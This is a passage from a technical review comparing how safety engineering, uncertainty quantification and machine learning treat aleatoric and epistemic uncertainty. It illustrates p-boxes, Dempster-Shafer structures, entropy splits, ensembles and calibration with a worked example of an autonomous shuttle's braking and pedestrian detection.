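The box so far leaves out any error in the braking formula itself. Roy and Oberkampf estimate the error in a model's form by comparing its predictions with experiments. They draw the cumulative curves of the predictions and the measurements, and take the area between the two as the error. The area has the same unit as the output. Suppose the model predicts four test stops of 8.0, 8.5, 9.0 and 9.5 m, and the shuttle stops after 8.4, 8.9, 9.4 and 10.1 m. The area is then the average gap between the ordered values, 0.45 m.

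Experiments rarely cover the conditions that matter most, so a second step extends this error to conditions without data. The analyst fits a trend to the errors at the tested conditions and adds a margin for the trend's uncertainty. The result widens the p-box on both sides. If an error of 0.45 m applied at the crossing, the shuttle could rely on only 12.55 m of the gap, and the worst-case chance of overrunning would rise from 42% to 56%.

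Both steps have weaknesses. Roy and Balch concede that the area does not distinguish good agreement with few data from poor agreement with many. They also note that the extrapolation fails where different physics applies, as it would for the shuttle if a film of water lifted the tyres off the road. Any measurement inside the model's p-box also counts as no error. Roy and Oberkampf consider this leeway appropriate when the experimenters failed to record an input, but it means that a vague enough model can never fail the comparison.

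Illustrating numerical error requires harder equations than the shuttle's. Roy and Balch calculated the thrust of a supersonic nozzle on a grid of 64 cells and got 2,785.9 newtons. Extrapolating from much finer grids gave 2,815.4 newtons. They multiplied the difference by a safety factor of 1.25 and treated the result, about 37 newtons, as an interval on either side of the prediction.

Specialists disagree about how to treat numerical errors. Some treat them as random and add their variances, which gives a smaller total because random errors partly cancel. Roy and Oberkampf call that approach unfounded because numerical errors behave like a constant bias. They add the full magnitudes of the errors instead. A year later, Roy and Balch described the choice between probabilities and intervals for numerical uncertainty as an open question.

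### What one distribution cannot express

An interval for friction conveys less information than any distribution does. A uniform distribution from 0.4 to 0.7 implies a 50% probability that friction is below 0.55, whereas an interval with the same bounds implies only that 0.55 is possible.

A p-box extends this to quantities that also vary. It sets a lower and an upper limit on a cumulative distribution, and the true distribution can be any that fits between them. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In a parametric p-box, the analyst knows the family of the distribution, such as the normal, and gives intervals for its parameters. In a distribution-free p-box, the distribution can have any shape between the limits, including some that make no physical sense. The distribution-free version assumes less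 but usually gives wider results.

A p-box gives only the outer limits of what is possible. Dempster-Shafer theory can also represent evidence that supports a range of values without favouring any value inside it. The analyst assigns weights, which add up to 1, to whole sets of values. Suppose the shuttle's developers weigh their evidence about today's road as follows:

| Evidence points to | Friction between | Weight |
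|---|---|---|
| A dry surface | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Wet leaves | 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.1 |

The belief in a statement is the total weight of the sets that lie entirely within it, and its plausibility is the total weight of the sets that overlap it. For the statement "friction is at least 0.46", the belief is 0.6, which comes from the dry surface alone. The plausibility is 0.7 because it also includes the uncommitted 0.1, which is compatible with the statement. Using a single probability would require dividing that 0.1 between the statement and its negation. Combined with the variation in speed, these weights put the chance of overrunning between about 2% and 17%, a much narrower range than the interval alone gives.

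Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, group real numbers, intervals, distributions, p-boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures together as "uncertain numbers". They show that an analyst can always convert a p-box into a Dempster-Shafer structure and back, but several structures can lead to the same box, so converting a structure into a box may lose detail. Separately, assessors apply Dempster-Shafer belief functions to arguments in safety cases.

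### One figure or a range

According to *Alternative metrics for design decisions*, engineers commonly calculate a single failure probability that combines both kinds of uncertainty. For the shuttle, they would usually replace the friction interval with a uniform distribution and average the chance of overrunning across it. The result is about 4.2%, so about 95.8% of stops end in time and the shuttle appears to meet the 95% requirement.

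Bayesian analysts can give friction a probability distribution even though it has one fixed value today. The main argument for a single probability is that it helps the town decide whether to run the service. The town can weigh a 4% chance of an overrun against the benefits, but it can do little with a range from 0 to 42%.

Bayesian methods also let an analyst update a distribution with new data. Li and colleagues point out that neither p-boxes nor fuzzy models, which grade values by how possible they are, have a built-in way of doing this. Bayes' theorem defines how ten skid tests would shift the distribution of friction, whereas an analyst with an interval needs a further rule to decide when to move its ends. An interval's sharp ends are also an odd way to describe knowledge, because few engineers consider a friction value of 0.40 entirely possible and 0.39 impossible.

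The case for keeping the interval begins with the uniform distribution, which claims knowledge that the developers do not have. Somebody equally ignorant might spread the probability evenly over the braking distance at a given speed instead of over the friction. At 10 m/s, that distance runs from 7.3 to 12.7 m. The two choices seem equally neutral, but they give different answers:

| Treatment of friction | Chance of overrunning | Are 95% of stops in time? |
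|---|---|---|
| Interval from 0.4 to 0.7 | Almost 0 to 42% | Not assured |
| Uniform over friction | 4.2% | Yes |
| Uniform over braking distance at a given speed | 6.5% | No |
| Normal, with 95% of its probability between 0.4 and 0.7 | About 3% | Yes |

Roy and Balch found a similar effect in their nozzle. They had no information about the state of the thin layer of air along the wall, which affects thrust, so they represented its effect as an interval for the nozzle's exit radius. The thrust that the nozzle would reach with 95% confidence was between 2,648 and 2,714 newtons. Replacing the interval with a uniform distribution over the same range gave 2,689 newtons, about 40 more than the developers could guarantee. The replacement was harmless in this case because both 2,648 and 2,689 exceeded the required 2,600, though numerical error took up most of the remaining margin.

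People can also mistake the averaged figure of 4 in 100 for a frequency. If friction at the crossing is 0.4 today, the shuttle will overrun in about 42 of every 100 stops, and if it is 0.7, the shuttle won't overrun at all. Hardly any friction value in the range would produce 4 overruns in 100 stops. The averaged figure describes the developers' beliefs, but the town's requirement is about the share of stops that overrun.

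Bayesian analysts can avoid this mistake and still use distributions. In a hierarchical model, one layer represents beliefs about friction and a second represents the variation in speed. Li and colleagues note that analysts can report the first layer explicitly instead of averaging over it, much as Kaplan and Garrick did with their curve over possible frequencies. With the uniform distribution, there is a 20% probability that the chance of overrunning exceeds 5%, and a 10% probability that it exceeds 17%. The town learns far more from these figures than from the average, although the figures still depend on the choice of distribution.

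The average alone is a poor summary for a requirement on how often something fails, even if it comes from a well-founded distribution. An interval is the better choice when the distribution would be a guess and further measurement could narrow the range. If the limits are so wide that no design could pass, the interval is no longer useful, and developers who have solid evidence about friction would do better to use that evidence in a hierarchical model.

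Choosing between them does not address conditions that the developers left out. Black ice can lower the friction coefficient to 0.15, and the shuttle then needs 34 m to stop from 10 m/s. Every row in the table is based on the assumption that this cannot happen. Roy and Oberkampf list assumptions about the environment among the uncertainties that are hard to identify, and no amount of sampling between 0.4 and 0.7 would reveal this assumption.

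### Type A and Type B in measurement

Metrologists, who study measurement, use a division that looks similar, between two ways of evaluating uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, while a Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or experience. Their standard reference, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, defines both types. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

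These types describe how somebody arrived at a figure, and the Guide explicitly denies that they indicate any difference in the nature of the uncertainty. Either type can therefore be aleatoric or epistemic:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The spread of the shuttle's speed, calculated from its logs | The variation between individual tyres, taken from the supplier's data sheet |
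| Epistemic | The uncertainty about the average friction of one patch of road after ten skid tests | The uncertainty about the same patch, judged from a handbook |

The mathematics also differs. The Guide bases both types on probability distributions and expresses both as standard deviations, so that a laboratory can combine them in one total. A metrologist who knows only the limits of a quantity commonly assigns it a uniform distribution. For friction between 0.4 and 0.7, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.087. Roy and Balch call it erroneous to replace intervals with supposedly equivalent distributions. A developer who takes a friction figure from a measurement report should therefore find out whether its standard deviation came from data or from two limits, since it is impossible to tell from the number alone.

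### A modelling choice with consequences

Specialists also disagree about what makes an uncertainty aleatoric. Li and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make both depend on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks gathering data or refining the model could reduce it, and aleatoric if not.

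The shuttle's friction illustrates their view. Today's value at one crossing is fixed, and a skid test would reveal it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. In a model of all stops during a year, friction varies from stop to stop, and the developers might treat it as random. If a year of records showed that it varied uniformly between 0.4 and 0.7, independently of speed, 4.2% would be a real frequency of overruns. Roy and Oberkampf similarly treat the length of one specific manufactured part as a fixed unknown, and the length of any part from the production line as a random variable.

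The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how detailed the model is, as it did for the physicist who filmed the coin toss. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* describes how, in earthquake forecasting, a simpler model has more aleatoric and less epistemic uncertainty because the causes of ground shaking that it leaves out appear as chance variation.

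This makes the division between variability and ignorance look dispensable. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard found the distinction ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. The panel was also troubled that equally valid choices of model could lead to different decisions. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen keep the division for practical reasons. It shows which uncertainties can be reduced, and it helps prevent a serious error in calculating joint failures, because shared ignorance makes random events statistically dependent.

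Suppose the shuttle has two identical brake controllers, and either one can stop it. The engineers suspect a flaw in the design. With a credence of 0.1, the flaw exists and each controller fails on 1 demand in 100. With a credence of 0.9, there is no flaw and each fails on 1 demand in 10,000. Whichever is true, the two controllers fail independently of each other. The average failure probability is

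0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109

Squaring this average gives a joint failure probability of about 1.2 in a million. But the two controllers share a design, so, as with the identical cameras, the engineers must square first and average afterwards:

0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.00001

This is 10 in a million, about 8 times as high, because the first failure is evidence about the second controller. Before any failure, the engineers put the second controller's probability of failure at about 0.1%. Once the first has failed, the flaw is very likely real, and they raise that probability to about 0.9%. The NRC calls this effect state-of-knowledge correlation. It is much larger here than for the cameras because the possible failure probabilities differ by a factor of 100. With three controllers, cubing the average would give a result about 77 times too low.

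Now suppose that the design is sound but the factory produces 1 faulty controller in every 10, at random. The numbers 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 are the same as before, but the two controllers now fail independently, so squaring the average is correct. An analyst who treats doubt about the shared design as variation between units will therefore greatly overestimate the protection that the second controller provides.

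The error can also make a system look less safe than it is. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider reliability over time, where the same unknown affects successive demands. If a single controller of the suspect design faces 100 demands, the average failure probability gives a 10.3% chance of at least one failure. The correct figure is 7.2%, because failures cluster in the case where the flaw exists. Treating shared ignorance as independent chance thus exaggerates the danger when a single failure is enough to cause harm, and understates it when the safety case relies on a backup.

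## How machine learning defines and measures uncertainty in a prediction

An engineer can put an interval around each input of the shuttle's braking formula because friction and speed have a physical meaning. The pedestrian detector may have millions of parameters, none with a physical meaning, so machine-learning researchers usually measure uncertainty in the output instead. For a single camera image, they ask how uncertain the detector's prediction of a pedestrian is and how much of that uncertainty more training data could remove.

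### Noise in the label and ignorance of the model

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) summarises the standard view, which divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the label given the input. The label "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" does not always follow from the image, because of measurement errors or because the image lacks relevant information. Of all the images with a certain grey smudge at the kerb, perhaps half show a person and half a post. This uncertainty would remain even if the developers knew the true probability of each label. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the right model. The detector has learned from a limited sample, so its estimate of the probability may be wrong, and more examples could correct it.

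As with the coin, the split depends on the model. If the shuttle also had a laser scanner, it might clearly identify the smudge as a post. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention.

### Splitting the entropy

Most researchers measure the two parts with Shannon entropy. For a yes/no label with probability p, the entropy in bits is

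H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a binary label with probability p is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the label is hardest to guess, about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99 or 0.01, and zero when the label is certain.

Suppose that training leaves a range of plausible parameter settings w, each with some probability. Setting w gives the image a probability p_w of showing a pedestrian, and the detector's overall prediction is the average of these, p̄. The split then follows in three steps:

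1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄).
2. If somebody revealed the right setting w, the entropy H(p_w) would remain. Nobody knows which setting is right, so the aleatoric part is the average of H(p_w) over all plausible settings.
3. The epistemic part is the difference between the two. It equals the average of Σ p_w(y) log₂[p_w(y)/p̄(y)], summed over both labels y, which measures how far the single settings diverge from their average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all settings agree.

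In symbols, with E for the average over settings:

H(p̄) = E[H(p_w)] + I(y; w)

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. The formula has the same structure as the earlier variance split for the coin, but uses entropy instead.

Nobody can compute the average over all settings of a large network. Developers usually approximate it with a deep ensemble, training several copies of the network from different random starting values and averaging over the copies. Wimmer and colleagues note that the computation needed for training usually limits an ensemble to between five and ten members. An ensemble this small can easily miss plausible settings, which distorts the epistemic part in particular. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network many times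 with random parts switched off.

Suppose the shuttle's detector is an ensemble of four networks, and two difficult images come in:

| Image | Scores for "pedestrian" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grey smudge at the kerb | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A street performer dressed as a box | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. For the smudge, each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. For the performer, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits, the epistemic part, come from their disagreement. If the split is right, training images of people in costume would help with the performer, while a better camera or a closer look would help with the smudge.

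The average score alone does not distinguish the two images. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a recent proof that no function of the averaged prediction can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble avoids this limit because it also provides the individual scores.

But the ensemble members share their training data and usually their design. If the training images include no wheelchair users, all four members may give a wheelchair user a score of 0.01. The total uncertainty is then only 0.08 bits and its epistemic part is zero, despite the serious gap in the training data. Independently written programs tend to fail on the same demands for a similar reason.

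For numerical predictions, developers can split the variance instead. If the four members estimate a pedestrian's distance as 10, 10, 14 and 14 m, each with a variance of 1 m², the aleatoric part is the average variance, 1 m², and the epistemic part is the variance of the four distances, 4 m². In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, the terms apply to returns instead of labels. A return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action. If the shuttle learned this way when to pull out at a junction, the aleatoric part would be the spread of returns due to varying traffic, and the epistemic part would be the uncertainty due to its limited experience of manoeuvres it had rarely tried.

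### Disagreement and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues tested the entropy split against properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. The measure should be zero when the learner is sure of one probability, and highest when the learner considers every probability equally plausible. It should grow when the learner's beliefs spread out around the same average, and stay the same when they shift up or down without spreading.

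Mutual information fails the requirement that complete ignorance should score highest. If every bias of the bent coin from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and 0.28 as epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the forecaster knows that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and finds the two equally plausible. That forecaster knows far more about the coin than someone who has never seen it tossed.

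Mutual information also changes when the range of plausible values shifts but keeps the same width. It is 0.04 bits if every value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally plausible, but 0.07 bits if the range is 0 to 0.4. When the average belief is fixed, a wider spread always raises mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fail to grow as beliefs spread out, but they are mistaken, because their example changes the average belief too.

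They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance. The 0.28 bits correctly measure how much learning the coin's bias would help, on average, to predict the next toss, but they do not measure how little the forecaster knows. A developer who treated mutual information as a measure of ignorance might see 72% of the uncertainty about an unfamiliar object labelled aleatoric and wrongly decide that more training images would not help.

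A related problem is that the aleatoric estimate depends on epistemic uncertainty, because a learner that has not identified the right model cannot reliably estimate how noisy the labels are. Defining total uncertainty as the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts makes this worse. Before any training, the total and the epistemic part should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, however noisy the labels are.

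Their experiments, on the small image collections and networks common in 2022, also gave odd results. When they reduced handwritten digits and small photographs to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate stayed very low for most of the methods. In another test, they trained networks to distinguish upright rectangles from flat ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples variations around one trained network, almost only the epistemic estimate rose, and total uncertainty was about five times as high as with the ensemble. The share of uncertainty classed as epistemic therefore depended heavily on the method.

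### Competing definitions and a decision-based alternative

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 article on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists nine approaches to defining the two terms and shows that some contradict each other. In its main example, training has left only two possible models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no", much like the ensemble's split over the street performer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible, because training has ruled out nearly all of them. Other researchers define it by how much training data lies near the input, and the example does not give enough information to apply that definition.

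Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. If the shuttle's network is too small to represent the true relation between images and pedestrians, some error would remain even with unlimited data. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data cannot remove would count this error as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic because a larger network could remove it. The article also describes a chatbot that can ask the user a follow-up question. Its uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far, but the user's next answer may remove it. The article recommends keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication, then stating exactly which uncertainty an estimate should capture and for what task.

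Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose to replace the division altogether. In their view, researchers use two words for at least four things: how unsure a model is, how much new data would change that, how well the model predicts, and how much the data themselves vary. They start from the decision that somebody has to make. A loss function states how bad each action is for each true state of the world, and the uncertainty is the loss that the decision-maker expects after choosing the best action:

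uncertainty = smallest value, over all actions a, of E[loss(a, y)]

This formula gives the variance when the action is to state a single number and the loss is the squared error. It gives entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Entropy is therefore the right measure only for some decisions.

The shuttle has to decide whether to brake. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit and failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 1,000. For a pedestrian probability p, braking has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving on has one of 1,000p:

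| Probability of a pedestrian | Entropy | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | Brake | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | Brake | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | Brake | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | Almost 0 | Drive on | 0.01 |

Entropy is highest when the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, although the decision to brake is easy there. It is close to zero near 0.001, where the decision is hardest because braking and driving on have almost the same expected loss. The weakness of comparing expected losses is that somebody has to say how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, although any rule for when to brake implies an answer.

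Bickford Smith and colleagues estimate how much uncertainty is reducible by comparing the current uncertainty with the uncertainty they expect after more data. The answer depends on how developers collect the data, since another thousand recordings at noon would do little to reduce uncertainty about images at dusk. In theory, the irreducible part is what would remain after unlimited data. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount.

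They treat mutual information as an estimate, often a poor one, of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. For the bent coin, the estimate is 0.28 bits, but unlimited tosses will remove 0.92 bits if the bias turns out to be 0.99 and none if the coin is fair. In simple models that allowed exact calculation, the error was large after a few observations and shrank as their number grew to 1,000. Mutual information is still useful for choosing which images people should label next, and it did better at this than total entropy in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. They suggest that such choices depend on what the model will learn in the next step, which mutual information tracks more closely than it tracks the long-run reduction.

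### Whether the two estimates separate in practice

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a standard network. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions that the entropy formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order, so an image with a high aleatoric estimate usually had a high epistemic one too.

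Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks learn less about them. By the benchmark's estimate, this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. The benchmark also reports a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate estimators, the distance between an image and the training data and the ordinary uncertainty of a single network.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If noise and ignorance occur in the same images, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. They therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time and watched both estimates. In one experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other, they swapped the labels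 of between 0% and 100% of the examples, which should change mainly the aleatoric one. The loss of accuracy in each experiment served as a stand-in for the true uncertainty.

With the entropy split, both estimates usually responded to the change that they should detect, but they also responded to the other one. For deep ensembles, the strength of this unwanted response, as a correlation from 0 (none) to 1, was:

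| Ensemble | Aleatoric estimate responds to amount of data | Epistemic estimate responds to label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), trained from scratch | 0.902 | 0.312 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted | 0.904 | 0.985 |

The epistemic estimate succeeded on ImageNet, which shows that the high correlations in the earlier benchmark are not conclusive. But the aleatoric estimate failed in all three cases. The result for the pretrained ensemble is the most relevant to the shuttle, because developers often start from a pretrained network to reduce the data and computing time they need. De Jong and colleagues also note that their tests measure averages over a whole dataset. An estimate can perform well on average and still be wrong for the image the shuttle is processing.

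The direction of the failure also differs between studies. In most of Wimmer and colleagues' tests, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, whereas de Jong and colleagues usually saw it rise in networks trained from scratch. The training schedule may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds when they had less data, because networks with too little training give vague predictions, which raise the aleatoric estimate under the entropy formula.

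Later work often uses a separate method for each estimate to keep the two apart, but they can still be strongly correlated. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 in one of its models. *HybridFlow* (2025) treats correlations near zero as a sign of better separation, and reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlations among the methods it compared on three numerical datasets.

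A low correlation between two uncertainty estimates is weak evidence that they measure different things, since two random number generators would also produce one. In a test on one set of texts, *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* trained separate parameters for each estimate and found correlations of about 0.17 to 0.21 between them. But the epistemic estimate had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the model's errors, so it gave almost no information about when the model would be wrong. These figures come from a single random seed.

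*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for texts from the same collection. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between several output layers and trains a separate layer to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Removing that layer reduced the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and its reference values from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the epistemic estimate unchanged. The paper concludes that a model cannot learn about ambiguity from disagreement within an ensemble and needs explicit examples of it. The shuttle's developers could get such examples by asking several people to label each image, but people may also agree on a wrong label.

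### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, roughly 90% of the images that score about 0.9 should contain a pedestrian. Developers check this by grouping test images by score, then comparing each group's average score with its share of pedestrians. If the scores are too high or too low, developers can often correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them into probabilities. They choose the constant using separate data, and applying it does not change which label scores highest.

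Calibration holds for a group of images, not for each one. Suppose that among images with a score of 0.9, 95% of those taken in daylight contain a pedestrian but only 70% of those taken at dusk do. With four daylight images for every one at dusk, the overall share is 90% and the detector looks calibrated. In winter, when half the images are taken at dusk, the share falls to 82.5%. If a fifth of all images contain a pedestrian, a detector that gives every image a score of 0.2 is also calibrated, but it is useless for telling which images contain one.

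Gillis and Trappenberg warn that corrections such as temperature scaling improve calibration only for data similar to the training data, and work less well as conditions change. These corrections also don't measure the detector's epistemic uncertainty.

An epistemic estimate is harder to calibrate because there is no frequency to compare it with, as there is when developers count pedestrians. Developers cannot observe how far the model is from the right one. The scale of the estimate also depends on the measure they choose. Gillis and Trappenberg compare mutual information with two measures that average the divergence between every pair of members. For the street performer, mutual information is 0.92 bits, while the pairwise measures give about 3.2 and 0.46. The measure that gives 3.2 has no upper limit, so a single overconfident member can dominate it.

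Two lines of work from 2026 seek a reference against which to check epistemic estimates. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* trains its epistemic estimate on the model's error minus the part due to ambiguity, but that estimate hardly tracked errors. In the February 2026 version of their paper, de Jong and colleagues combine the four responses from their two experiments into one error score, and they show that developers can lower it by adjusting how much of the network dropout switches off. This is closer to calibration, because the score measures whether the estimate changes when the model's knowledge does. It still does not relate a value such as 0.4 bits to how often the model misses. Gillis and Trappenberg list calibration under changing conditions among the open problems. One of them helped develop a calibration method, but nobody has yet compared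 it with the standard measures under such conditions.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as an image of a snow-covered street for a detector trained in summer. These inputs should produce high epistemic uncertainty, and some frameworks put them in a separate category called domain uncertainty. To make the shuttle slow down for them, developers need a score that rises with unfamiliarity and a threshold at which the shuttle slows.

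Total entropy is unreliable for this purpose because it is high for the grey smudge, which may be familiar, and low for the wheelchair user whom all four members confidently miss. Mucsányi and colleagues tested alternatives on an equal mix of ordinary photographs and photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage lowered accuracy by 27%. Given one photograph of each kind, the weakest method scored the damaged one higher in 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%. The best method used distance from the training data, but it had been tuned on damage of this severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. Tuning a score on snow and fog gives a developer little evidence of how it will respond to an object that nobody thought of.

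### Safety and average loss

Machine-learning researchers have also taken a definition of safety from engineering. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so an injured pedestrian counts but a badly compressed video does not. Like Knight, Varshney distinguishes risk from uncertainty by whether the probabilities are known. Risk is the expected severity of harm under known probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is present when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

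Standard training deals only with risk. It looks for the model h with the smallest average loss over m training examples:

average loss = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L measures the difference between the prediction h(xᵢ) and the label yᵢ. A low average loss is weak evidence of safety if the examples come from different conditions than those in service, or if some situations are so rare that the training set hardly includes them. In those rare situations, the model's output depends on its built-in assumptions instead of data. The loss also usually doesn't reflect harm to people, so missing a person on a bench may count the same as missing one in front of the shuttle. Varshney adds that a good long-run average offers little protection when a system makes only a few predictions, each with serious consequences.

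One engineering remedy is a safety reserve. Instead of minimising the average loss under one assumed set of conditions, developers look at every set of conditions that they consider possible and limit how far the model falls short of the best model for each. Suppose they can choose between two detectors:

| | Misses per 1,000 encounters by day | At dusk | With 10% of encounters at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
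| Detector A | 0.22 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Detector B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |

Detector A, the earlier one, missed 2 pedestrians in 9,000 daylight encounters and 6 in 1,000 at dusk. It has the better average at the assumed share of dusk encounters, so training for average loss would favour it. If the developers do not know that share, B is the safer choice. B misses at most 0.68 more pedestrians per 1,000 than A, on a route with only daylight encounters, while A misses up to 5 more per 1,000 than B, on a route with only dusk encounters. If these rates are exact, B also meets the town's limit of 1 miss per 1,000 whatever the share. Choosing B reduces the harm that could result from not knowing the share, but an average over assumed conditions does not measure that reduction.

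Prediction entropy does not measure safety in this sense because, as the braking example showed, it does not account for harm. It treats uncertainty about a pedestrian the same as uncertainty about a litter bin. With more than two categories, a developer can at least find out which ones the members disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides mutual information into one contribution per category, so the developer can see how much of the disagreement is over "pedestrian".

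A more basic obstacle is that entropy is calculated from the model's own probabilities, and even mutual information requires a probability for every plausible model. In Varshney's terms, treating those probabilities as known reduces the problem to one of risk. Epistemic uncertainty, as he uses the term, arises when nobody can justify the probabilities, for example because the recordings may not represent the streets where the system is used.

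Varshney describes how this affects a common safety measure, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and a person decides instead. Models tend to report low confidence near the boundary between two categories. This works where there are many training examples, because the boundary then lies where the categories overlap. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position is largely arbitrary, and an image far from it can receive an unjustifiably high confidence score. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, however confident the model is. The shuttle has no driver, so in such cases it would have to stop or call a remote operator.

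## Where the three fields classify the same uncertainty differently

A detector can assign a probability near 1 to a clear road when there is a pedestrian on it. Machine-learning measures of uncertainty are then close to zero, while a safety engineer counts a miss. Both results can be correct, because the measures describe a prediction about one image and the engineer uses the count to calculate a rate for a whole service.

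### Four points of difference

| | Safety engineering | Uncertainty quantification | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | A failure rate, such as misses per 1,000 encounters | A model's output, such as a stopping distance | The label of one image |
| Relative to which model | A model of the demands on the system and of how its parts fail | A formula or simulation of a physical process | The trained network, or the family of networks it comes from |
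| Who can reduce it, and when | Designers, testers and operators, before and during service | Whoever can measure an input or refine the model, usually before a design decision | Developers, by training on more data |
| Over what unit | An encounter, a mile or an hour | One event, such as a stop, or the share of such events | Usually one frame |

How much more data can reduce uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate uncertainty about inferred quantities from uncertainty about predictions. Going from 10,000 encounters to 70,000 would make the estimate of the shuttle's miss rate, an inferred quantity, much more precise. Predicting the label of a grey smudge would remain just as hard. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about risk assessment, where more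 data improve the estimated distribution but the variability remains. The error bar on a failure rate is therefore epistemic, even though failures occur at random.

The fields also use "model" differently. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain that physicists usually mean their theory of the underlying physics and their simulation of the detector, while machine-learning researchers usually mean the trained function or the class of functions it belongs to. Machine-learning researchers rarely know much about the process that produced their data, such as photographs of cats and dogs, so their epistemic uncertainty is mostly about the network's parameters. Duarte and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty is largely unrelated to what physicists call systematic uncertainty. They advise physicists to treat a trained network as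 a fixed function, and its architecture like any other choice in an analysis.

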